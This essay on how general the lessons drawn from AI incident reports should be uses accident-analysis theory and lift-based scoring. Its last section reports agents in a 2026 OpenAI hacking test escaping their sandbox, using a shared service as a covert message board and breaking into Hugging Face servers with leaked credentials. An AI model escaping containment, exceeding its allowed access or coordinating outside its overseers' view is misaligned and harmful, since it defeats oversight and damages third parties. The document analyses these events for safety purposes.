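# How General Should the Lessons from AI Incident Reports Be?

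## What a lesson's level is and how to score its predictions

An AI incident report is a written account of a case in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. Companies write them about their own products, and regulators, journalists and independent researchers write them too. Most end with lessons, and a lesson is useful only if it applies to something besides the event it came from. Investigators disagree about how widely a lesson should apply. They can blame one faulty piece of software, a type of fault that many systems share, the way a company made its decisions, or competition across an industry, and each explanation leads to quite different precautions.

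In an invented case, a furniture retailer puts a support chatbot on its website, and for eleven days the chatbot tells customers that they can return an opened mattress within 90 days for a full refund. The retailer dropped that policy in the spring. Sixty customers buy a mattress because of this answer, try to return it and cannot get their money back. The chatbot searches a stored copy of the retailer's help pages before it answers, and the program that updates the copy adds new pages without deleting withdrawn ones. A tester noticed old pages in the copy two weeks before launch and asked for a delay. Her manager kept to the date because the autumn sale was about to start and two rivals had launched chatbots that month.

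The component-level lesson is about one technical fault. This update program keeps withdrawn pages, and anyone who runs it should repair it. The class-level lesson is about the recurring type of fault, which can affect any chatbot that answers from a copy of documents that somebody else keeps changing. The organisation-level lesson is that the retailer let a launch date override a tester's warning, a habit that could do damage in its payment system as easily as in its chatbot. The industry-level lesson is that retailers were racing one another to launch before the sales. The last two lessons both involve deployment pressure, which is pressure from deadlines, rivals or revenue targets to release or test a system faster than its safety work allows.

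All four lessons can be true at once. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a complete cause as a minimal set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable. Flicking a switch lights a lamp only if the bulb works, the wiring is sound and the power is on. People call the switch the cause because it moved last. In the mattress case, the withdrawn page was the last condition to change, like the switch, and the manager's decision was one of the conditions already in place, like the wiring.

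### Incidents, near misses and causes

Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted a definition of an AI incident for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. Other schemes have since borrowed it. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the mattress case qualifies.

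A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The retailer's wrong answer would have been a near miss if the retailer had caught it before anyone relied on it. Perset and Aranda put near misses under a separate term, "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts them as incidents. Its editors' paper, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), includes "near harm" in its working definition and gives the example of driverless Uber cars running red lights. Legal definitions of what companies must report are mostly narrower than either. For counting failures, the OECD usage is easier to work with because it separates harm from the mere possibility of harm.

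Any score for a lesson depends on the number of failures counted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If sixty mattress failures, one per customer, count as sixty incidents, a lesson about the update program appears to predict a great deal, but not if they count as one. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to catalogue "variants", cases that share their causes and the AI system with a known incident and do similar harm. This defines a repeat at the component level, so a second retailer that ignored its tester and launched a quite different faulty chatbot would not be a variant of the first.

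Investigators also distinguish proximate causes from root causes. NASA defines a proximate cause as the event, together with the conditions just before it, that led directly to the bad outcome and without which the outcome would not have happened. In the mattress case, the proximate cause is the withdrawn page in the stored copy. A root cause lies further back in the chain, and NASA's definition ties it to "organizational factors", which cover budgets, staffing, policy and management decisions. Investigators should keep going until they find organisational factors or run out of data, and they may record the root cause as undetermined if no such factor stands out.

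An investigator who follows those instructions will report an organisation-level lesson nearly every time. A tally of root causes across NASA's reports would therefore be weak evidence that organisations matter more than components, because the definition largely determines the answer. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, a text for people in charge of facilities, defines the root cause more neutrally, as the fundamental reason whose correction will stop this and similar occurrences, at this facility and at others under the same control. Either a faulty program or a bad manager could meet that definition. Naming a root cause in this sense also predicts that similar occurrences will stop once it is corrected, which can be checked later.

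AI investigators are starting to adopt the wider approach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions), recommends that insurers push for reports on the system's design and training, the outside conditions that set off the failure, and the agent's own errors of observation, reasoning or action. These topics are all at the component or class level. The proposal gives equal weight to organisational decisions, citing aviation, where investigators routinely examine maintenance schedules and staff training as well as the broken part. Aviation's practice is a reason to collect this information, but finding out whether organisation-level lessons predict the next AI failure requires a way to score their predictions.

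### Scoring a lesson

A lesson becomes testable when someone rewrites it as a rule for flagging future cases. "Flag every chatbot that runs this update program" can be applied as written, but "Flag every company that puts speed before safety" first needs something observable to check, such as whether a launch went ahead while a tester's objection was still open. The assessor also has to flag cases before the outcome is known, because after a failure, a manager who kept to the launch date looks reckless, and an assessor looking for signs of pressure will easily find them.

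Suppose that *F* out of *N* deployments fail, and that the rule flags *K* deployments, of which *H* fail. Three measures follow:

- Coverage = *H* / *F*, the share of later failures that the lesson would have flagged. Statisticians also call it recall.
- Precision = *H* / *K*, the share of flagged cases that did fail.
- Lift = (*H* / *K*) ÷ (*F* / *N*), the failure rate among flagged cases divided by the failure rate among all cases.

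Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies deploy chatbots and 20 of the deployments (2%) fail. The component-level rule flags the 10 deployments that run the faulty update program, and 4 of them fail. The organisation-level rule flags 400 deployments that launched over an open objection, and 16 of them fail. Competition between retailers is present in all 1,000.

| Lesson | Flagged | Flagged and failed | Precision | Coverage | Lift |
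|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component-level | 10 | 4 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Organisation-level | 400 | 16 | 4% | 80% | 2 |
| Condition present in every case | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 100% | 1 |

An inspector using the component-level list checks two or three deployments for every failure found, but misses 16 of the 20 failures. With the organisation-level list, the inspector finds 16 of the 20 but has to check 25 deployments for each. Which list is better depends on how much time each check takes and how bad a failure is. If a check takes an hour and a failure ruins people's lives, 400 checks are worth doing. But if each check delays a launch by a month, few companies will put up with a list that is wrong 96% of the time.

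Part of the gap in lift arises because broader rules have a lower maximum lift. Lift also equals coverage divided by the share of cases flagged, and coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a rule that flags 40% of all deployments cannot have a lift above 2.5. The organisation-level rule's lift of 2 is close to the maximum for a rule of its breadth. A general lesson with a low lift may therefore still be good for its level. It is harder to say how broad class-level lessons are, because that depends on how the investigator defines the class. For example, "chatbots that answer from copied documents" might include 50 deployments or 500.

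The weakness of specific lessons is that they rest on few cases. If one of the four flagged failures had instead occurred in an unflagged deployment, the component-level lift would drop from 20 to 15. The same change would lower the organisation-level lift from 2 to just under 1.9.

Published studies often compare flagged cases with unflagged ones instead of with all cases, which can give a quite different result. In the example, 4 of the 600 deployments without an overridden objection fail, about 0.67%. The flagged group fails at 4%, which is six times the unflagged rate but twice the rate for all deployments, a lift of 2.

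None of these measures can be calculated from failures alone. *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk* (French, 2021) lists schedule pressure among the recurrent causes of NASA's mishaps, citing Apollo 1, the Space Shuttle and the 2005 DART mission. French labels the list as personal opinion, and it may well be right. But calculating the lift for schedule pressure would require knowing how many missions ran under the same pressure without a mishap.

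A lesson should be scored out of sample, on cases that played no part in forming its prediction, preferably later ones. A lesson drawn from the mattress incident fits that incident because the investigator made it fit. Out-of-sample tests are uncommon even among researchers who use statistics routinely. *The Challenge of Prediction in Information Systems Research* (Shmueli and Koppius, 2008) found that models aimed at out-of-sample prediction were rare in that field. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) reports a count of 1,072 papers published in two leading journals between 1990 and 2006, of which 52 were empirical papers with predictive claims and seven had done the predictive modelling or testing properly. AI is probably no further along. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and contrast it with epidemiology and aviation, where forecasting incidents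 is established practice.

### Causing, predicting and acting

Incident reports tend to conflate whether a condition causes failures, whether it predicts which cases will fail, and whether anyone can do something about it. The same condition can get a yes on one of these questions and a no on another.

Rothman and Greenland give an example of a cause that predicts nothing. Certain fowl need both the right genes and yellow corn to develop yellow shanks. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees yellow shanks in only one strain, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each has missed a real cause because it did not vary on the farm. Competition between retailers is like the first farmer's corn. All 1,000 deployments were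 made under it, so its lift is 1 and it doesn't help predict which of them fail. To learn whether it causes failures, one would have to compare these deployments with others made under less competition, perhaps in another country or decade.

A feature can also predict failures without causing them. Chatbots that draw many complaints in their first week may well fail more often later, and a regulator could sensibly inspect them first, but deleting the complaints would not make anyone safer. Differences in detection can create a similar non-causal link. Rothman and Greenland describe a case in which researchers found more endometrial cancer among women taking oestrogen. Two critics suggested that the drug caused bleeding, which sent women to the doctor, who then found cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer. Later data refuted that explanation for all but a small fraction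 of cases. The concern still applies to AI, because a company that keeps careful logs will find more of its own failures than a careless one.

Even a true explanation can predict badly. Shmueli's account of why begins with the gap between an idea and its measurement. "Deployment pressure" is an idea, an open objection on launch day is a measurement, and some of the idea gets lost on the way. Estimation is the other difficulty. The expected error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

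expected error = natural variation in the outcome + bias² + estimation variance

Bias is error from using the wrong model, and estimation variance is error from fitting a model to a limited sample. A detailed and accurate model can have little bias and still predict worse than a cruder one if there are too few cases to estimate its details. Few AI incidents have been fully investigated, so detailed organisational explanations are vulnerable to this problem.

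An investigator also cannot divide the blame for a set of failures into shares that add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 12 among people who smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink and 4 among those who only smoke. If the differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases among people who do both, and drinking accounts for 8. The total exceeds 12 because some cases needed both. So even if 70% of AI incidents have organisational causes, every one of them could also have technical causes, and fixing either kind could prevent an incident that has both.

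Acting on a lesson can mean inspecting the cases it flags or removing the condition it names. The scores above measure the first use, and lift is a poor guide to the second. Repairing the update program could prevent at most 4 of the 20 failures. A rule against launching over an open objection would prevent about 13, if the whole difference in failure rate between the 400 such launches and the other 600 is causal. About 3 of the 400 would still fail, at the 0.67% rate of the other 600. Removing competition could prevent anywhere from none to all 20 failures, and we can't narrow that range because the data contain no deployment without competition.

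The people who can act also differ by level. A programmer can repair the update program in an afternoon, and the retailer's board can give testers the power to stop a launch, but no single retailer can end the race with its rivals. This affects which lessons investigators record. In NASA's method, as French describes it, investigators keep asking why each event happened until they reach a permitted stopping point, one of which is a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. The rule is practical because a recommendation nobody can carry out is of little use. But a company that investigates itself this way will seldom reach an industry-level lesson, even when competition contributed heavily to the failure.

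## The case for specific lessons and the case for general ones

Most theorists of industrial accidents would advise the mattress retailer to look well beyond its update program. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists four methods of accident analysis that safety researchers have used widely since 2000, and in all four the investigator looks beyond whatever person or part failed last. But the theories behind the methods differ on what the earlier causes are, and some support less general lessons than one might expect. The theorists had mostly ships, reactors, chemical plants and aircraft in mind, so applying their theories to AI takes some extrapolation.

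### Latent conditions and drifting work

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes two ways of explaining mistakes. The person approach is to blame individuals for being forgetful, careless or weak. The system approach is to examine the conditions they work under and build defences against error. Reason pictured those defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with accidents happening when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and violations by people at the controls. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers leave in a system long before an accident. Latent conditions last longer than slips, and people can find and repair them before anyone is hurt, so Reason made them the main target of safety work. According to Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, he developed the model over about ten years, while taking part in debates that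 also involved Jens Rasmussen and Charles Perrow.

A latent condition can be technical or organisational. The retailer's update program was keeping withdrawn pages before any customer asked about a refund, so it fits Reason's description, just as the manager's freedom to overrule a tester does. His theory favours lessons about lasting conditions over lessons about the last mistake, but those conditions can be bugs or habits. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), an aviation scheme that builds on his model, goes further towards organisational lessons, because two of its four levels are set aside for management before any investigation begins. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the levels as unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences.

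Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave pressure a much larger role. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the company goes broke; past the second, the work is more than the staff can bear; and past the third, it is unsafe. Managers push away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from the second by saving effort. Both tend to move the work towards the third. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and eventually an ordinary variation may take someone past the third boundary.

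Backup safeguards make this drift hard to see. If a plant has several defences, breaking one has no visible effect, so cost-cutting can wear them down for years without an accident. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the disaster to people in separate departments who were trying to save money when they made choices about ship design, loading, passenger numbers, berths and timetables. None of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used up. He argues that if some extra precaution had removed the "root cause", another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. This is a serious argument against component-level lessons, but it depends on a claim that can't be tested, about what would have happened if the ship had not capsized when it did.

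In the terms used here, Rasmussen paired an industry-level cause with a class-level remedy. He thought safety campaigns worked only while somebody kept up the pressure, and he doubted they would bring much further improvement. He preferred to show workers where the boundary of safe operation lies and let them practise coping near it. That boundary depends on the hazard, so he insisted that researchers study how to control risk in a particular system, or type of system, instead of looking for general results across all of them. A chatbot company that followed his approach would accept that competition wears down its testing, and work out which tests matter most for chatbots that answer from copied documents.

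### How CAST climbs from a tank to the regulators

The engineer Nancy Leveson published another model, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in 2004. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be an operator, a program, a board or a regulator. Each controller acts on the level below it, receives feedback, and makes decisions from an understanding of the situation that may be wrong. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as keeping a chemical away from water.

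Causal Analysis based on STAMP, or CAST, applies the model to an accident that has already happened. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* sets out nine steps, which analysts need not finish in strict order:

1. Identify the system and the hazard.
2. State the safety constraints.
3. Draw the control structure, with each controller's duties and feedback.
4. List the events just before the loss.
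5. Work out why the physical safeguards failed.
6. Go up the structure, asking at each level how and why the level above allowed the failure below.
7. Examine communication and coordination.
8. Examine how the controls weakened over time.
9. Write recommendations.

The sixth step moves the analysis from equipment to management. The book demonstrates it with an invented accident at a chemical plant called Citichem. Rain gets into a tank in a unit that the plant has shut down. When a large order arrives, the plant restarts the unit. Water reacts with the chemical, a relief valve jams, and a toxic cloud kills more than 400 people in the neighbouring town. The physical analysis leads to straightforward repairs, such as keeping rain out of the tanks and redesigning the valves.

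One level up, a maintenance worker had found water in the tank, and his manager had told him to get it "bone dry". The worker was on a fourteen-hour day, thought the water was condensation, and had nobody to check the result. His manager was short of time and staff, and nobody at Citichem seemed to be responsible for investigating such a finding. The manager protested to the plant manager about unsafe orders but never mentioned the water. The operations manager needed a level gauge that would take two weeks to arrive, so he borrowed the one on the spare tank.

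The plant manager ordered the restart without knowing about the water or the missing gauge. Head office, facing price cuts by British competitors, had threatened to move production to Mexico and had ignored his warning that more production without more resources would cut safety margins too far. It also kept the plant's chemicals secret from the town for competitive reasons, so the hospital could not prepare. The city had approved a children's park next to the plant and refused to pay for updating a ten-year-old evacuation plan. No state law required Citichem to disclose its chemicals, and a full analysis would also examine state and federal controls. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) analyzes a data breach at the retailer TJX in the same way, adding a layer for company management and then one for regulators.

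A CAST analysis produces lessons at every level, but too many of them. The Citichem example ends with 36 numbered recommendations, several with sub-parts, even though Leveson omits some of the physical ones. She acknowledges that a complete analysis may produce more recommendations than a report can practically include, and that no algorithm identifies the ones that would prevent the most accidents. So CAST is a good way to collect candidate lessons, but analysts still have to use judgement to choose among the levels.

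The evaluations of CAST don't settle that choice either. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how Maggie Stringfellow analysed the crash of a Predator drone with an extended form of STAMP. She found every factor in a published HFACS analysis and some additional ones, mostly at higher levels, including problems in how the US aviation regulator approved such flights. For *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory* (2021), Thomas, Birla and colleagues taught CAST to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who applied it to two real events. Most of what the staff found was absent from the official investigations, and the participants unanimously thought the agency could benefit from CAST. Stringfellow and Thomas had both helped with the Citichem analysis, so neither was a neutral judge. More importantly, both evaluations relied on counts of causes or on participants'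 opinions, and neither tested whether the extra causes predicted any later accident. A longer list of causes will probably raise coverage but may well lower precision.

A recent software case shows the difference, though it did not involve an AI failure. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) reanalyses an incident in which Google Maps showed "(balance)" after the names of some American cities. The word came from a US Census dataset, which lists Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The original analysis found two root causes. The tool for evaluating new data could not detect wrong city names, and the import policy did not say how to sample the states. The proposed repairs included flagging special characters, checking prominent cities, and forming a team to review high-impact datasets.

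Barroso used CAST to ask why the people involved had thought they were doing the right thing. The import team believed its policy would catch any problem, because earlier datasets had been uniform and this was its first import of Census city data. This time the errors were concentrated in a few states, and the specialists missed them. The engineers were slow to remove the dataset because they didn't know how big the problem was, and because neither they nor the import team was clearly responsible for the decision. Growth in the datasets was behind both failures, because it had weakened the existing checks.

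Barroso overstates the difference between root cause analysis, which Barroso labels "technical only", and CAST, which includes organisations. The original root cause analysis found a gap in the import policy, which is an organisational fault. CAST mainly adds a better class-level lesson here. A rule that flags brackets will catch the next "(balance)", but a warning that spot checks miss errors concentrated in a few places could also catch misspelled streets or missing bridges, and Google could test it on its next large import.

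### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, an American sociologist, doubted that better management could remove the risk from some technologies. In the 1980s, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he argued that this risk comes from two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will occasionally combine into a large one. Perrow called such failures "normal accidents" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

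Extra safeguards help less than hoped, since each adds another part that can interact with the rest. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict procedures from the centre, and Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both. His lesson is that owners of systems with both properties should simplify them, loosen the coupling or, if the possible harm is bad enough, do without them. The lesson is broad, but it is still class-level because it concerns one type of system.

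Other researchers answer Perrow by pointing to "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous systems and, in Reason's words, have "less than their fair share of accidents". Reason describes them as constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure. If Perrow were entirely right, good management should make little difference in such organisations. But they count as highly reliable because they have had few accidents. To show that their preoccupation with failure is the reason, researchers would also have to look for equally preoccupied organisations that had many accidents. Perrow's view is also hard to test, because he expects major accidents to be rare, so thirty safe years at one plant are little evidence against him.

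### What specific lessons have going for them

Citichem's 36 recommendations include protecting the tanks against rain and establishing a corporate safety policy. A manager can assign the first to a named crew, and an inspector can check the tanks for water after a storm. An inspector can also confirm that the safety policy exists, but will find it much harder to tell whether managers will follow it when the next big order comes in.

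Specific claims are also easier to prove wrong. Leveson recounts that studies of the DC-10 airliner put the chance of losing engine power and damaging the wing slats during takeoff at less than one in a billion flights. This happened four times in the first few years. Those events raised no alarm until the failure led to an accident, but they were enough to show that the estimate was wrong. A general claim such as "commercial pressure endangers flights" may be true and important, but four events could not refute it.

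Defenders of general lessons reply that a repair can be easy to verify and still do little good. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compares the search for a single root cause to whack-a-mole, in which a company keeps removing symptoms and keeps having the same accident. Leveson makes the same criticism of an investigation into a chemical spill from an overfilled tank. The investigators recommended better procedures for filling that tank and answering its alarms, but said nothing about the plant's other processes.

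The complaint is fair, but it only justifies making lessons one level more general. An instruction to write alarm procedures for every hazardous process in the plant is class-level, and an inspector can still check it. Some organisation-level lessons can be checked too. Leveson recommends that Citichem stop production whenever a safety device is out of order, and an auditor could compare maintenance and production records to see whether it does.

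A worse problem with general lessons is that an investigator can fit them to almost any failure afterwards, so each new accident that fits gives them little support. Rasmussen himself holds that commercial success in a competitive market means working near the edge of accepted practice. If so, investigators will find competitive pressure behind every accident, but they would have found it behind the successes too, so its lift is close to 1. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents seem to disprove a model of safety until somebody explains them, in hindsight, as fitting an existing paradigm.

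One reply, in slides on the website of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, compares such conditions to smoking. Smoking causes lung cancer even though some people with lung cancer never smoked. In the same way, pressure can cause accidents even if some happen without it. The analogy is good, but epidemiologists made their case by comparing smokers with non-smokers, and safety researchers need the same kind of comparison for pressure.

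Specific explanations can also be stretched to fit an accident. According to Rasmussen, people at work almost never follow rules exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by obeying all of them. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, so Rasmussen is not surprised that reviews blame human error in 70–80% of cases.

### Where an investigation stops

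Nothing in the facts of an accident shows where to stop tracing its causes. An investigator of the mattress case could go from the withdrawn page to the update program, the manager, the rival retailers and the investors who wanted growth, and then ask what made the investors impatient. Rasmussen concludes in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that anyone who identifies causes after the event depends on a practical rule for stopping. Barroso lists some reasons why engineers settle on a particular event: it is familiar, it explains the incident simply, somebody can act on it, or it is politically acceptable. Investigators also sometimes stop because they run out of information.

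Some of these reasons are reasonable. A company should prefer causes it can act on, and NASA's method allows for that. Another answer, from CAST, is to follow the control structure and ask who had, or should have had, the duty to enforce the safety constraint. But the analyst also draws that structure and can choose whether to put a regulator at the top. In the nuclear trial, Thomas and colleagues recorded that participants were confused about "keeping things at the appropriate level". They attributed the confusion to inexperience and recommended more practice.

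Official instructions also influence where investigators stop. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used what it calls complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect combine to produce the accident, and they generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that those causes then typically become the specific problems that people fix. The study compared manuals, though, and a stronger test would be to give two teams the same accident and different instructions.

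Investigation methods, like NASA's definition of a root cause, give us reason to distrust tallies of causes. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) describes the standard method in Swedish nuclear power, which gives human, organisational and technical factors equal attention. If investigators using it blamed the three about equally, the method alone could explain that result. In AI, investigators may instead neglect organisational causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a causal chain that starts with organisational practices, but their three categories for AI agents are system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. An investigator who uses those categories will record a poor system prompt but may never ask who rushed to release it. The recorded causes may still be correct, and investigators can check them in the usual way,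 by using them to predict later failures.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, distorts lessons at every level. In the tank spill, the investigators wrote that the evidence "should have been sufficient" for the control room operator to realise that the tank was filling. But Leveson notes that the panel showed the valve closed, the flow meter showed no flow, and a colleague at the tank had seen none. One alarm was broken, which the operator didn't know, and the one that did sound went off about once a month for trivial reasons. Managers can be judged unfairly in the same way, because after the mattress failure the tester's warning stands out from all the warnings that came to nothing.

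Leveson's remedy is to reconstruct what each person knew at the time and to assume that most people mean well. This is kinder and probably more accurate, but it nearly always leads the analyst to a general lesson, because if everyone acted sensibly on what they knew, the fault must lie in the information, the workload or the rules. Writing down predictions before the next failure guards against both this bias and the one Leveson's remedy is meant to correct.

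### What each theory predicts about recurrence

The theories disagree about what should happen after a company repairs the fault that caused an incident.

| Position | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific lessons suffice | The repaired fault stops causing harm and total failures fall | The fault disappears but total failures stay level |
| Reason | Later failures exploit conditions that were already present, and repairing those conditions prevents several kinds of failure | Later failures rarely involve any condition that an inspector could have found beforehand |
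| Rasmussen | While pressure continues, safeguards erode and failures return by another route | Companies under steady pressure make specific repairs and stay safe for years |
| Leveson | Changes high in the control structure prevent more later accidents than changes to equipment | Companies that change only their equipment do just as well |
| Perrow | Complex, tightly coupled systems keep having accidents under good and bad managers alike | Well-managed companies have far fewer accidents with the same type of system |

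To tell these positions apart, researchers need to count both repeats of the original fault and failures of all kinds. Suppose the mattress retailer repairs its update program, and the next year its chatbot gives out customers' addresses. The component-level lesson has worked, in that no withdrawn page has misled anyone since the repair. The new failure fits Rasmussen's prediction only if the retailer was still overriding its testers.

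Rasmussen's prediction that another cause would release the accident "at another point in time" also needs a deadline, because without one nobody could ever show it to be wrong. An assessor should decide in advance how long to wait, perhaps three years, and what counts as the same accident. The definition matters because the prediction will nearly always be right if any harm from any chatbot counts, but seldom if only another refund dispute does.

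## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident read at each level

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case suits a comparison of levels because OpenAI's defences failed twice, so the second failure tests whether a lesson drawn from the first was general enough. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service by the next day and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents got out by a different route on 8 July.

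The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to learn the most its models could do. The agents worked inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet and the rest of the company's systems, but they could reach a shared package service inside OpenAI because they needed software packages. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. These details, and most of the dates below, come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

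### From a note in May to the break-in

The first signs came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get online through the package service, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May more agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they did not have to exploit any flaw to do this.

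By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, with some help from tips on the board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account leaves out what the team did about it.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. The staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it took the service down late on 4 July.

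Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that agents controlled the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' logins and built a replacement. By the end of 6 July they had removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of request agents could send. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the service's developer. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed that day. But the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board, which on-call staff had identified nine days earlier.

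OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, about 47 hours after the replacement service went online, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had started a second message board. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used exposed logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories.

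Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, OpenAI staff started shutting the tests down after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. They found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### What a lesson from 6 July would have flagged

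Suppose that on the evening of 6 July an investigator at OpenAI had written one rule for each level, and a colleague had applied the rules to the tests that were about to restart.

| Lesson | Rule | Flags the resumed test? | What else it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component-level | Runs that can still use the flaw found on 5 July | No | Nothing, once the repair is in place |
| Class-level | Supposedly isolated runs that can reach a shared service | Yes | Many harmless research runs |
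| Organisation-level | Tests that restart before leaders know what the agents did | Yes | Unknown |
| Industry-level | Tests at companies that are racing rivals to release | Yes | Nearly every test at a leading AI company |

The component-level lesson was correct, and the repair seems to have held, because the agents used a separate flaw on 8 July. But the lesson didn't prevent that second exploit, which counts against relying on specific lessons. Between 26 June and 13 July, agents exploited at least three separate flaws in the same package service, so an investigator who wrote a new component-level rule after each one would have kept missing the next.

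The class-level rule does better because it can be applied without knowing what the next flaw will be. OpenAI partly applied it on 6 July by limiting the kinds of request that agents could send. This could have stopped agents from exploiting some flaws nobody had found yet. After 20 July, OpenAI applied the rule fully by cutting research runs off from the package service altogether and, at first, blocking all their outgoing traffic. If it had done this two weeks earlier, the route that agents took on 8 July would have been closed.

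That rule would also have stopped researchers from installing packages. OpenAI had designed its research environment so that many runs fetched software through the service, and most of those runs presumably did no harm. Without a count of them, nobody can calculate the rule's precision.

A third possible lesson, between these two, is to distrust this particular program whatever its latest flaw. This would have flagged the resumed test as well as the class-level rule did, and it would have been easier to act on. The class-level rule is worth the extra effort only if other shared services fail too, and there is a little evidence that they do. On 26 May, agents in a different research run misused OpenAI's web cache, a separate service that gave some runs controlled access to the internet, to create their own relay on Hugging Face.

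The investigator could also define the class by the task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A rule that flags unsolved tasks would therefore flag 22% of all tasks and 93% of those discussed, for a lift of about 4.2, where the maximum for a rule that broad is 4.5. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

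Somebody could have written this rule in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the experts who built the benchmark had speculated that a few tasks might be impossible. The first trouble in May had also involved tasks that agents could not finish in the intended way. But these figures are not an out-of-sample test, because they come from the incident that suggested the rule. They also measure which tasks agents talked about, which is much less serious than breaking into another company.

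The organisation-level rule is harder to judge. It flags the resumed test because the responsible leaders did not know about the message board. But a manager on 6 July could have honestly said that the problem had been explained, because the staff knew how the agents had gained control and had repaired the flaw. The staff had not explained why agents on separate tasks were helping one another, or why the agents were trying to get out at all. So the rule works only if it specifies what leaders must know before a restart, and working that out requires a class-level understanding of how agents behave.

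The industry-level rule flags the test along with everything else, for a lift close to 1.

This exercise is somewhat unfair, because anyone who writes the rules now knows what happened on 8 July. Only the component-level lesson has a clear record from the time, in the repairs themselves. The class-level lesson has a partial one. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a Frontier Risk Report documenting 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some were sandbox escapes, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts. So by 6 July it was publicly known that agents sometimes try to escape their sandboxes. The report could have justified treating the June takeover as another example of a known problem, although OpenAI could not have learned from it which service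 to watch.

### OpenAI's technical explanation

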